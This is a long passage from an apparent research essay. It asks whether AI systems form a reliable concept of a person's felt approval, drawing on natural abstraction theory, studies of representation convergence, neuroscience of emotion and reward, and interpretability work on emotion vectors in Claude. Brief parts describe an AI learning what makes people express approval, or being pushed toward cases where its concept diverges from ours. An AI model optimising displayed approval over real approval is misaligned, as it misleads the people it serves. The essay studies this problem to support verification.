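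Felt approval now fails both conditions. However many cues the observer has, about 0.39 bits of uncertainty remain. Knowing the feeling also no longer makes the cues independent, because someone who smiles politely also tends to give polite thanks. Among people who disapprove, any one cue is positive 26% of the time. Two independent cues would both be positive about 7% of the time, but these are both positive 17% of the time.

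Expressed approval still passes both tests. The cues are independent given the display, and any four of them leave only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. A learner that only has to predict these cues can do so just as well if it tracks the display and ignores the feeling. So we should expect such evidence to produce a crisp concept of expressed approval, but the theorem gives no guarantee about felt approval.

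A probe trained to detect felt approval could score 90% by detecting only displayed approval, because the two match in 90 people out of 100. An auditor could easily miss this unless she tested the probe on the other ten, who disapprove but politely show approval, and found that it was wrong about all of them.

Knowing who the polite people are would only reduce the observer's remaining uncertainty from 0.39 bits to 0.2 bits. The observer could then trust everyone else's display completely, but polite people always show approval, so their displays carry no information about what they feel.

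### Evidence that could restore felt approval

The learner needs evidence that politeness doesn't affect. Ana's later conduct might provide some, since she can thank the AI warmly and never use it again. Suppose her decision whether to use it again matches her feeling with probability 0.9, whether or not she was polite. After a display of approval, the odds that she really approves are 5 to 1. If she then drops the AI, the odds become 5 to 9, so the probability that she disapproved is 64%. If she also complains to her sister, and this sign is equally reliable and independent, the probability rises to 94%. If she instead uses the AI again and doesn't complain to her sister, the probability of hidden disapproval falls from one in six to one in 406.

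This would make felt approval useful for prediction, because a model that tracked only the display would fail to predict when a polite customer leaves. But one extra source isn't enough to make felt approval a natural latent, because redundancy requires leaving that source out, which puts the observer back at 0.39 bits. The learner needs at least two sources that politeness doesn't affect, each sufficient without the other. An AI that observes the same people for years would have many such sources, but one that learns from short video clips might have none.

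Conduct has other causes as well, of course. Ana may keep using the AI because her company has already paid for it.

A more awkward problem is that later conduct may be evidence of something other than the feeling. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is a system that changes at random until only one part of its original state survives and most of the rest is scrambled. The surviving part is a natural latent between the system's early and late states. Similarly, Ana's annoyance at the report may be gone by evening, while her opinion that the AI gives honest reports may last for months. That opinion connects her behaviour today with her behaviour next month. A learner that observed her over months would therefore benefit from a concept of her settled attitude, which is closer to judged approval than to the momentary pleasure that Byrnes's circuit responds to.

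To learn what Ana feels in the moment, the learner needs involuntary signs from that moment, such as a pause before "great work". Without these, it needs either fiction that reports feelings directly or feelings of its own.

### Encoding and the choice of observations

In a 2023 critique of Wentworth's programme, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that his theorems concerned infinite limits, while the abstractions we care about are finite. The 2025 theorem largely resolves this problem by including explicit error terms. Two of the critique's other objections still matter to an auditor.

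One objection to these arguments is that the mathematics measures how much information a variable contains, regardless of how it is encoded. A one-way permutation, for example, keeps all the information in its input but scrambles it in a way that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. An AI's latent could likewise determine whether Ana approves even though no probe we could train would recover the answer. Real networks are unlikely to encode information this inaccessibly, since their own later layers have to use it, but the mathematics doesn't establish this, so it needs separate evidence. Wentworth agreed with the objection and said that encoding had become his main research problem.

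The critics also objected that the answer depends on how we divide the world into observations. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of either one reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. The redundancy disappears if we instead describe the pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one division, because things mostly interact with what is near them in space and time. The critics weren't convinced, since physicists find it perfectly reasonable to use the centre of mass.

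With approval, the choice of division matters even among divisions that respect space and time. If we divide a single meeting into Ana's face, her voice and her words, the natural latent is her expressed approval. If we divide her behaviour by month, it is her lasting opinion. Expressed approval is more useful to an AI that mostly has to predict the next few seconds, and lasting opinion is more useful to one that plans a year's work with her. The theorem doesn't settle which to choose, so the auditor would have to know what the AI's training required it to predict.

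### Whether the boundary depends on who draws it

Where a tree ends doesn't depend much on anyone's tastes, but this is less clear for values. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argues that "human" is a natural abstraction just as "tree" is, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would learn a simple representation of human values.

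He later explained that the 70% was for the hypothesis together with a narrower claim, that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and he raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure whether "human values" are a natural abstraction in their own right. He put the chance that an AI would come to pursue them without special effort at only 10–20% even if the simple representation exists, and about 10% overall. One reason is that a learner may score better by modelling the process that produces its training labels, much as the AI in Byrnes's example learns what makes Hugh express approval.

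Felt approval meets this standard fairly well. People care about being liked, and whether Ana likes someone is a fact about one person that the people around her often need to predict. Considered approval meets it less well, because working out what Ana would think with full information and time to reflect seems to require knowing almost everything she values.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, is the best-known sceptic of natural abstraction. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that their views of AI differ mainly because Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AIs to think in alien concepts wherever it matters. Wentworth gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right, in which case he expects research on the insides of networks to find only weak correlations that don't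 generalise well.

In his reply, Yudkowsky says he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects bigger differences in concepts related to action, and the biggest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. His example is the concept "easy to understand". A system that doesn't experience effort might have no such category, or might have seven categories for the different methods that solve a problem. He considers human values heavily reflective. When someone asked for more examples, another commenter suggested "appealing", which is close to approval.

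However, what Ana finds appealing is separate from what an AI finds appealing. It is a fact about Ana, who is part of the AI's environment, so the AI has to get it right to predict her. One commenter made this argument about human values in general. Wentworth later said something similar about Yudkowsky's own example, that "easy for a human to understand" could be a natural category for any mind that predicts humans, though an AI wouldn't use it as we do. This may be enough for verification, because the auditor only has to find the concept, even if the AI doesn't share the feeling.

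The natural-abstraction argument works less well for borderline cases. People decide whether a grudging nod counts as approval partly by imagining what they would mean by it. An AI without such feelings only needs to distinguish cases as finely as prediction requires, and it might have three categories where we have one. Attaching a reward to any of the three would push the AI towards cases where its category differs from ours.

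Byrnes counts things related to people's feelings among the easier targets for a reward, and complicated descriptions of what people would want among the hardest. Feelings seem to be a hard target by Yudkowsky's test, since it is hard to think of anything more dependent on the mind that has them. The two disagree partly because they have different AIs in mind. Byrnes is thinking of one that might have feelings of its own, which would give it some of the same internal reference points as a person. A language model only reads about people, so Yudkowsky's worry applies more strongly to it.

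### Whether separately trained networks agree

The best way to test the natural abstraction hypothesis is to train different networks separately and compare their concepts. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work to support their own view.

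Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large networks score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. They corrected for this by measuring how similar the networks looked when the data was shuffled so that captions no longer went with their pictures. After the correction, the trend towards a common overall geometry largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were near neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were.

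*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. It compares 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 image-text pairs, using two measures: near neighbours and the shortest set of links that joins all the items. On both measures, all 204 pairings agreed more than expected by chance, and agreement generally rose with model size.

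They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. When a mismatch of about 10% reduced a link's weight by nearly two-thirds, 39% of the agreement between neighbours remained. When a mismatch of 1% reduced it by as much, 6% remained. The second standard is very strict, so the 6% isn't alarming in itself, but the tendency of larger models to agree more also weakened as the standard tightened. Different models may place the same scenes near each other, but an auditor shouldn't expect a scale of approval she measured in one model to carry over to another.

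Shared design may also account for some of the similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models, which have random weights, were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.864 against 0.612. It used a measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, but the higher score for untrained models is still a reason not to treat similarity as a sign of shared learning. This concern applies much less to comparisons between images and text, because an untrained vision model has no way to match a photograph of a harbour with a sentence about boats.

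Other researchers have compared individual concepts, which is closer to what an auditor would do. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write roughly two million stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, in areas such as honesty and deception or compassion and cruelty. In each of six models from three families, they computed a direction for every pair by subtracting the average activations on one side from the average on the other. They found that the directions form a geometry that the models share.

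This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find a concept of approval, since many of these concepts are just as social. But the researchers chose the concepts and gave every model the same stories. The result shows that the models can all tell apart things that people have names for, and is weaker evidence that they would divide up social life this way on their own. The direction found for a concept can also depend on which opposite it is contrasted with, which is why Scherbakov and colleagues treat the pair as the unit. The direction for approval versus disapproval therefore needn't match the one for approval versus indifference.

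A sparse autoencoder finds features in a model's activations without needing a list of concepts in advance. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one with a single dictionary of features for four small language models from different families. It captured 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as four separate dictionaries did. However, the training rewarded features that worked across models, so the result doesn't show that the models learned the same features independently. When researchers train dictionaries separately and match them afterwards, the features correspond only in part. Some of this mismatch comes from the method, since dictionaries trained separately on the same network also differ.

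Training data also affects how a network represents concepts. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and one of eight other languages. In all 32 comparisons, adding the second language shifted the positions of English concepts more than changing the random starting point did, even after the researchers had aligned the models as well as they could. Some languages moved the same concept towards opposite ends of a contrast. Conventions about praise and politeness differ a good deal between languages, so one might expect such shifts in the concept of approval.

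All of these networks learned from text, pictures or video that they did not help produce. A brain-like AI would act and see what happens, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that convergence among models that predict the results of actions remains largely unexplored.

A useful test for approval would compare how networks represent four scenes: sincere thanks, polite thanks from someone who is annoyed, silent satisfaction and silent annoyance. If networks from many families represent the two kinds of thanks as similar and the two silences as similar, they have converged on expressed approval. If they represent sincere thanks as similar to silent satisfaction, they have converged on something closer to the feeling.

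## What human brains show about approval and pleasure

Byrnes's proposal copies human social drives, so the human brain is the nearest thing to a working example. Unlike networks trained on recordings, people also have feelings of their own and a lifetime of acting and seeing how others react. If even human brains had no single representation of another person's pleasure, an auditor would have little reason to expect one in an AI built along the same lines.

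Neuroscientists have mostly studied the parts of the concept "this person feels good about me" separately. Some have asked whether the brain represents another person's good or bad feelings the same way regardless of the evidence for them. Others have asked whether approval produces the same brain signal as other rewards, or whether pleasure is a single signal.

### Overlap and shared codes

Most of these experiments use functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for the activity of neurons. The scanner divides the brain into cubes a few millimetres across, called voxels, and each voxel contains a huge number of them. When two experiences raise activity in the same voxels, the same neurons may be responding to both, or each experience may be activating a separate population of neurons within those voxels.

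Research on pain shows that two experiences can activate the same brain regions without sharing a representation. Physical pain and social rejection activate some of the same regions, and so do feeling pain and watching someone else in pain. Many people concluded that each pair shared a representation. *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards* (Wake and Izuma, 2017) reports that when two later teams compared the detailed patterns of activity across voxels, the patterns were distinct in both cases.

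A better test is to train a classifier on one condition and try it on the other. Suppose a region has four voxels. Winning money raises their activity by 3, 1, 3 and 1 units, and hearing praise raises it by 1, 3, 1 and 3. The average rise is 2 both times, so comparing the averages would show perfect overlap. Subtracting the average leaves the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1 for money and −1, +1, −1, +1 for praise, so a classifier trained to recognise money from this pattern would get praise wrong.

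Without the subtraction, the classifier might learn only that activity goes up with money, and it would still pass the test on praise because activity goes up with praise too. It could also pass by detecting something else the two conditions share, such as alertness. Successful transfer is good evidence for a shared code only if the experiment rules out these explanations.

### Another person's feelings

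We can tell that a girl is happy from her face, or from knowing that her parents have just given her a puppy. *A Common Neural Code for Perceived and Inferred Emotion* (Skerry and Saxe, 2014) tested whether the brain represents emotion the same way in both cases. Participants saw faces with positive or negative expressions, and short animations in which only the situation revealed how the character felt. A classifier trained to tell positive from negative emotion in one set, using activity in parts of the medial prefrontal cortex (a region behind the middle of the forehead), could also tell them apart in the other.

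This is encouraging for an auditor, because a representation that responds to a character's situation can't be just a smile detector. However, each clip gave only one kind of evidence, so the experiment didn't test how the same code would respond when the two kinds conflict, as when someone smiles politely at a present she hates.

Other experiments extend the result to more kinds of evidence. Peelen, Atkinson and Vuilleumier (2010), in *Supramodal Representations of Perceived Emotions in the Human Brain*, had 18 people rate the intensity of five emotions from faces, body movements or voices, and found activity patterns shared across the three in the medial prefrontal cortex and part of the temporal lobe. *Shared Neural Codes for Emotion Recognition in Emoji and Human Faces* (2026) found that classifiers transfer between real faces and emoji, starting about 115 milliseconds after the picture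 appears. This transfer may mostly reflect the shapes of mouths and eyes.

These shared codes may depend on what people are trying to do. Vaessen, Van der Heijden and de Gelder (2023), in *Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions*, gave 13 people an unrelated task, such as listening for a change in a tone, while clips of frightened or happy actors played. Classifiers trained on the participants' brain activity could distinguish emotions within faces, bodies or voices, but none transferred from one to another. The researchers suggest that the shared code appears only when people deliberately think about emotions.

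If so, it matters for Byrnes's plan, because his AI has to use its emotion concepts whenever it notices people, without being told to. But the experiment is weak evidence about the medial prefrontal cortex. Vaessen and colleagues couldn't read emotions there even within a single type of clip, so they couldn't test whether the patterns transferred between types. *Cross-modal decoding of emotional expressions in fMRI* (2024) had the same problem. Transfer between making an expression and imitating one held up in repeat sessions, but the patterns for watching different expressions were too similar to tell apart.

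### Valence and finer distinctions

Even if the brain has a common code for good and bad feelings, that code may be a small part of how we represent what others feel. In a second experiment, reported in *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*, Skerry and Saxe (2015) had 22 people read 200 short stories, each about a character feeling one of 20 emotions. In one story, an airline loses Caitlin's camping gear and refuses to compensate her. Another group of readers picked the intended emotion 65% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing.

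A classifier could tell positive stories from negative ones about 60% of the time using activity in one part of the medial prefrontal cortex, and about 61% using another. These figures are low partly because the scanner took only one noisy measurement per story. An auditor can record a network's activations exactly, so these figures don't limit the accuracy she could achieve.

Skerry and Saxe then measured how similar the brain patterns were for each pair of emotions and compared the results with three descriptions of the stories. The simplest used only valence and arousal (how intense or activated a feeling is). Another used six basic emotions, and the third used 38 features of the event, such as whether somebody had caused it on purpose. In the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the 38 features matched the brain patterns best, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with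 0.06 for valence and arousal and 0.05 for the basic emotions. The differences were small but consistent across people.

An auditor who finds only valence would therefore miss distinctions that matter for approval. Zoe may be upset with you or upset for you. Both feelings are negative, so telling them apart requires knowing what happened and who caused it. Features like the 38 might distinguish them, but Skerry and Saxe point out that a flat list of features can't capture everything that distinguishes emotions. Someone who swears to keep to her diet and then eats a whole cake feels different from someone who does the same two things in the reverse order. Approval poses a similar problem, since "Zoe is pleased with Ahmed" and "Ahmed is pleased with Zoe" involve the same people and the same feeling but differ in who is pleased with whom.

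The brain may still place emotions on a kind of map, with valence on one axis and arousal on the other. When people navigate a space, activity in some brain regions varies with their direction of travel, in a pattern that repeats every 60 degrees. Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, looked for this pattern while 18 people watched faces change expression or read pairs of phrases that moved from one emotion to another. They treated each change as movement across the map.

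The pattern appeared in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the same region. Activity was slightly more similar for journeys aligned with the same 60-degree grid (a correlation of 0.080) than for journeys 30 degrees off it (0.073). A 60-degree grid repeats six times per circle, and patterns repeating three, four, five, seven or eight times showed no such effect. The grid's orientation also carried over between phrases and faces in both directions. With a map based on people's ratings of emotion categories, the orientation carried over only from phrases to faces, so the evidence for a shared map is promising but not yet secure.

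### Whether one code covers self and other

Byrnes's mechanism needs a single concept of pleasure that applies to both oneself and others. Skerry and Saxe's 2014 experiment gives some evidence that people have one. In one part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the activity patterns that distinguished other people's good feelings from their bad ones also distinguished good events from bad ones that participants experienced themselves. Skerry and Saxe cautiously describe this as partial overlap.

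The pain research suggests the opposite, since the brain patterns for felt and seen pain differ. But pain includes a lot besides unpleasantness, such as where it hurts, and someone watching has no reason to represent all of that as if it were happening to them. Both results can be right if the brain uses the same representation of how good or bad something is for one's own experience and for other people's, but keeps most of the rest separate.

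Some separation is also necessary, because a brain that couldn't tell its own pleasure from Zoe's would make bad predictions. *Overlapping Functional Representations of Self and Other Related Thought Are Separable Through MVPA* (2021) found that thinking about oneself and thinking about others activate overlapping parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, but in distinguishable detailed patterns. It also cites studies of brain damage, which are better evidence than scans that the brain uses a region for a given task. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex have trouble thinking about themselves, and patients with damage elsewhere don't have the same trouble.

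These experiments give some support for the shared concept that Byrnes needs, but the evidence comes from the cortex. His proposed circuit is in the hypothalamus or brainstem, and the experiments don't show whether the signal reaches it.

### Being approved of

Other experiments study how approval affects the person who receives it. In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008), Izuma, Saito and Sadato scanned 19 people on two days. On the first day, the participants chose cards and won 0, 30 or 60 yen each time. They then answered personality questionnaires and introduced themselves on video, believing that strangers would judge them. On the second day, each participant saw their own photograph with words that supposedly described the strangers' impressions, but the experimenters had chosen the words in advance.

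A good reputation and money both activated the striatum, a structure deep in the brain involved in reward and learning. The researchers took this as support for a "common neural currency". That interpretation was reasonable, but it rested on overlapping brain activity.

Nine years later, Wake and Izuma reanalysed the scans of the same 19 people using classifiers. In the left caudate nucleus, one part of the striatum, a classifier trained to tell a high money reward from none could tell high praise from none 59.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on praise and tested on money was right 55.3% of the time. They also compared the activity patterns for money and praise directly and found a correlation of 0.069. In the left putamen, which both rewards had also activated strongly, they found no significant correlation.

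The classifier results are less convincing because the classifier could have succeeded simply by detecting that both rewards raise activity. Wake and Izuma chose regions they already knew were more active for both rewards, and they don't mention removing the average level of activity when they describe the classifier. The correlation avoids this problem because it ignores the average, but it is tiny.

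Wake and Izuma themselves conclude that only a small subset of neurons responds to both rewards. They point to recordings from individual neurons in animals, which settle the matter more directly than scans can:

| Animal | Rewards compared | Neurons that responded to both |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | Juice and cocaine | 8% |
| Rats | Juice and alcohol | 15% |
| Monkeys | Juice and a drug | 0% |
| Monkeys | Juice and social images | 6% |

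None of these rewards is much like a good reputation, so the figures for human approval could be quite different. But these findings make it plausible that two rewards can activate the same region while mostly using different neurons.

More recent studies have confirmed the overlap but haven't tested the code much further. *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward* (2024) found that social and monetary incentives activate an overlapping network. *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* (2025) scanned 20 people and found no significant difference between expecting money and expecting a social reward, but some differences when the rewards arrived. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a small difference during the wait.

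### Who approves, and whether they mean it

The reward response depends on more than pleasant words. In *Sincere praise and flattery*, Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues (2023) had 34 students search for a letter T among Ls and then receive comments from cartoon faces. One face wrote "Excellent! Nice" after a fast answer and "Excellent! But slow" after a slow one, while another wrote "Excellent! Nice" after both. The right nucleus accumbens, a small part of the striatum, responded more to the first face, even though its comments were less flattering on average.

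This separates expressed approval from something closer to judged approval, and the brain seems to value the second more. It provides no evidence about felt approval, because the students knew that the faces followed rules and that nobody was pleased with them. "Sincere" here only means that the praise depended on how well the students did.

The response also depends on whose approval it is. *Reduced neural specificity for a romantic partner in the nucleus accumbens* (2025) compared patterns of activity while men waited for approval from their partner, a female friend or a male friend. Waiting for the partner's approval produced a more distinctive pattern in newer relationships than in older ones. *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self* (2013) found that people used social media more if their nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to gains in their own reputation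 than to gains in other people's.

All these experiments measure reward in the person who receives approval, not his representation of what the other person feels. An AI could have a reward signal that rises with praise without any clear concept of what the person giving the praise feels. If money and approval do share a signal, an auditor can't tell from the signal alone which of them caused it, so she has to trace it back to whatever in the world model set it off.

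### Wanting without liking

Byrnes's circuit learns to recognise other people's pleasure by starting from the agent's own, so it matters whether the agent's pleasure is a single signal. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued for decades that reward combines at least two things: "wanting", the pull towards a reward, and "liking", the pleasure of getting it. His *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) attributes wanting to a large brain system that uses dopamine, and liking to a few small "hedonic hotspots" that can amplify the pleasure of something like a sweet taste. Berridge suggests that this helps explain why intense desires are more common than intense pleasures.

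The distinction between liking and wanting is still standard. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* (2026) describes the two as relying on overlapping but distinct circuits, so the urge to eat can grow without a matching increase in enjoyment. The brain's own morphine-like chemicals, called opioids, seem to be involved in the pleasure. *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* (2025) found that music people enjoyed affected the brain's opioid system. Participants had chills an average of six times during the music scan.

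This makes it risky to treat activity in the striatum as pleasure. Someone whose nucleus accumbens becomes more active while he waits for approval may want it a great deal but enjoy it very little when it comes. Pleasure can also occur without reliably detectable activity there. *On joy and sorrow* (2025), which combined results from many studies of music and emotion, found that pleasant music activates the upper part of the striatum but found no reliable activity in the nucleus accumbens. It suggests that the structure's small size may explain this.

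If an AI learned about pleasure from a signal that mixed liking with wanting, its concept of others' pleasure would probably mix them too. Builders who copied the human arrangement would therefore have to choose which signal to train the predictor on.

### Pleasure across the senses

Liking may come in several forms. *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals* (Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues, 2014) compared brain responses to pleasant and unpleasant pictures and tastes. It found one code for how pleasant or unpleasant something was in visual areas, another in an area involved in taste, and a third, in the orbitofrontal cortex just above the eyes, that worked for both senses. Only this shared code also worked across people, so a classifier trained on other people's data could use it to predict how someone felt. This is about as close as brain research has come to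 a general representation of pleasantness.

*Common Sense in Choice* (2018) found something similar for value. People judged lotteries that they either saw or heard, and a classifier trained on brain activity from one sense told high-value from low-value lotteries in the other with an average accuracy of 59%. That average includes only the voxels that passed the test, so it is probably a little too high. The value someone places on a lottery is also closer to wanting than to liking.

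Newer work has used more varied pleasures. Savalia, Martin and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 53 young adults while they won money, watched social media clips, listened to music and recalled happy memories. They wanted to know whether the brain represents pleasant experiences as it does unpleasant ones, with both a general code and codes for particular types. A preprint on the same four experiences, *Neural representations and functional connections underlie distinct and shared positive affect*, reports that it does. Widely distributed activity predicted how good people felt in all four experiences, while smaller sets of areas, linked to the senses, each predicted it for only one type.

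The general code doesn't seem to require all the senses. Lettieri and colleagues, in *Dissecting abstract, modality-specific and experience-dependent coding of affect in the human brain* (2024), scanned people, some of them blind or deaf from birth, while they watched a full-length film, listened to it, or did both. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the team concluded that the brain has an abstract code for emotion whether or not a person can see or hear. This fits Byrnes's observation that blind people have normal social intuitions, though the study measured people's own emotions and not their understanding of others.

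This evidence suggests that the brain has a shared code for pleasure alongside several codes for specific kinds of pleasure. The interpretation of the shared code is still disputed. It might represent pleasantness, or how good an option is when we have to choose. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reviews evidence that the same regions track the value of money, smells, tastes, faces and landscapes, but questions whether this amounts to a common currency.

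### Who is pleased with whom

Of the parts that make up "this person feels good about me", "feels good" has the strongest support. Human brains seem to use the same code for whether another person feels good or bad when judging from a face as when judging from a situation, at least when people are paying attention to feelings. Weaker evidence suggests that this code also covers one's own feelings. The reward from approval probably involves some of the same neurons as other rewards, but the direct evidence for this in humans comes from one group of 19 people.

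Nobody has tested how the brain's representation of another person's feelings connects to its reward response to that person's approval. In the emotion experiments, participants read about the luggage of a character, Caitlin, who had no opinion of the participants. In the reward experiments, participants learned what others thought of them, but nobody checked how their brains represented those people's feelings.

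A suitable experiment wouldn't be hard to design. A participant makes a drawing, then hears a story in which Zoe is pleased or displeased with either his drawing or a phone call from her sister, and either shows her feelings or hides them. This gives eight kinds of story. Researchers would train a classifier on the participant's brain activity to tell whether Zoe is pleased or displeased with the drawing, using only stories in which she shows her feelings, and then test it on stories in which she hides them. If the classifier also responds to her pleasure about the phone call, it is detecting her mood rather than her approval.

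To check that the brain keeps track of who feels what about whom, researchers would add Ahmed and a drawing of his own to the stories. In half the new stories Zoe likes Ahmed's drawing and Ahmed dislikes hers, and in the other half it's the other way round. Every story has the same two people, one pleased and one displeased, so a classifier can tell the two kinds of story apart only if the brain represents who feels which. To find out whether the brain uses this information, researchers would have to change it and see what the participant then expects Zoe to do, which is far easier in a language model than in a person.

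## Locating another person's feelings inside a language model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, read and changed the representations of emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most capable language models at the time. They work at Anthropic, which built the model, and mainly wanted to learn how emotion concepts affect the model's own behaviour. To do that, they had to work out whose emotions the model represents and when, which is much of what an auditor looking for approval needs to know.

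### From stories to emotion vectors

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". They had Claude write 12 stories for each word on each of 100 topics, such as an employee who has to train his own replacement, for a total of 205,200 short stories. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so each story had to show the feeling through what the character did, said and thought. To check that the intended feeling was there, they read ten stories for each of thirty emotions.

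They then fed the stories back into Claude and recorded its activations at every token (a word or piece of a word) from the 50th onwards, by which point the feeling should be clear. If $\bar h_e$ is the average activation over all the stories for emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_k \bar h_k.$$

Subtracting the overall average removes whatever all the stories share, such as being fiction. The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so differences in topic should mostly cancel out too. Finally, the researchers recorded activations on unemotional dialogues, found the directions along which those activations varied most, and removed those directions from the vectors. This leaves one direction $v_e$ per emotion, and its dot product with the activations at any token gives a reading for that emotion.

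In a large collection of new, ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings for an emotion generally illustrated it. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes a harder test in which a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain and only the dose changes. As the dose rises to life-threatening levels, the reading for "afraid" goes up and the one for "calm" goes down. The words hardly change, so the vectors must be responding to the meaning.

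In a variation on this test, the user says he feels great because he has taken Tylenol and his pain has gone. If the dose is 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the reading for "terrified" rises in the later layers while Claude is still processing his message, even though he isn't terrified. The vector responds to how frightening his situation is, so an auditor who used it to measure his feelings would be badly wrong. The equivalent for approval would be a user who happily praises a report with a disastrous mistake in it.

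### What one axis says about pleasure

Similar emotions have similar vectors. The axis along which the 171 vectors differ most runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and it accounts for 26% of the variance. For the 45 emotions that also had valence ratings from an older study of people, positions on this axis had a correlation of 0.81 with those ratings. A second axis, which accounts for 15% of the variance, roughly follows arousal, with a correlation of 0.66.

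Claude has something like a general scale of valence, from bad feelings to good ones. But an auditor who knew only where each emotion falls on that scale would miss about three quarters of the variation between the vectors. Pride, relief and gratitude are all pleasant, for example, but Claude represents them differently. Skerry and Saxe found much the same in people, whose brain patterns for emotions depended on valence but also on what had happened and who had caused it.

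This fits the idea that pleasures share a component and differ in the rest. It is weak evidence that they share a single feeling, because the axis summarises averages over stories and could appear even if Claude had many separate representations of pleasure that happened to point in similar directions. The stories are also mostly about news and social events, such as an eviction notice or a cancelled surprise party, so they don't show whether Claude represents the pleasures of sunbathing and a cold beer in the same place.

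The list of words includes "pleased", "grateful" and "proud", but not "approving" or "admiring". It covers disapproval better, with "contemptuous", "disdainful" and "scornful".

Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the geometry surprising, and suspect that a much simpler model of word meanings would show something similar. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, tested this in Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. A language model first looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, before it processes any context. Vectors built from those numbers alone correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.72 for vectors taken two thirds of the way through the network, so a good part of the valence scale is already present in the tokens themselves.

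### Whoever is speaking, and the other one

The story vectors can't show how Claude keeps two people's feelings apart, because each story follows one character. To study this, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and randomly assigned each an emotion, so an excited human might be talking to a melancholy assistant. They then computed four sets of vectors: the human's emotion and the assistant's emotion, each during the human's turns and during the assistant's turns.

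The vectors for the human's emotion while the human speaks were very similar to those for the assistant's emotion while the assistant speaks. The vectors for each one's emotion while the other speaks were also very similar to each other. Claude therefore seems to have one set of vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other party. Emotions that are close together in one set are also close together in the other, but the two vectors for any given emotion are nearly at right angles.

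The researchers got the same result when they replaced the two labels with "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the pattern is not specific to humans or assistants.

Suppose that $p$ is the direction for "the speaker is pleased" and $o$ is the direction for "the other party is pleased", both of length one. If Claude is writing a cheerful reply to Ana, who is annoyed, its activations might contain $3p - 2o$. Because the two directions are at right angles, the reading along $p$ is 3 and the reading along $o$ is −2, and neither affects the other. An auditor who had found only $p$ would see that somebody is pleased and could easily conclude that it is Ana.

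She might well have found only $p$, because the vectors from the stories are closer to the speaker's set. If she built a detector the obvious way, by averaging activations over stories about approval, it would probably track the AI's own tone whenever the AI is talking. To measure how the AI represents Ana's feelings while it composes a reply, she needs the vectors for the other party. But those seem to include something of how the speaker might react to the other's emotion, so a reading that Ana is upset may be partly a reading of the AI's inclination to soothe her.

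This bears on Byrnes's mechanism, in which a predictor trained on the agent's own pleasure has to respond to Zoe's. If a brain-like AI were organised like Claude, the predictor would respond to Zoe's pleasure while she speaks, because her pleasure then lies along the direction that the agent's pleasure occupied when the agent was speaking. It would miss her pleasure while the agent speaks, when that pleasure lies along a different direction. This is fairly close to Byrnes's proposal, in which the signal about Zoe arrives when attention shifts to her and a separate gate is needed to mark it as hers. The comparison is loose, though, because Claude has no bodily pleasure to train a predictor on, and written dialogue has clean turns, whereas people can watch a listener's face while talking.

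A model's representation of its own rewards may also be related to its representation of other people's feelings. Hollowell describes a 2026 study by Han and colleagues, who derived an axis from rewards in reinforcement learning and found that it aligns closely with the valence axis of emotion vectors. That would help a hardwired circuit detect other people's pleasure from its own, but it would hinder an auditor, who has to tell the two apart.

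### Feelings that the model looks up

Ana's annoyance outlasts the sentence in which she expresses it, so a model that predicts her well has to have access to it later. One experiment used 16 short texts in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence mentions both people again. When the text returned to either person, the reading for that person's emotion was low in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low.

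This is the study's best evidence that Claude connects a feeling to a particular person. However, the case is easy because each text names both emotions outright, and the sample is only 16 texts.

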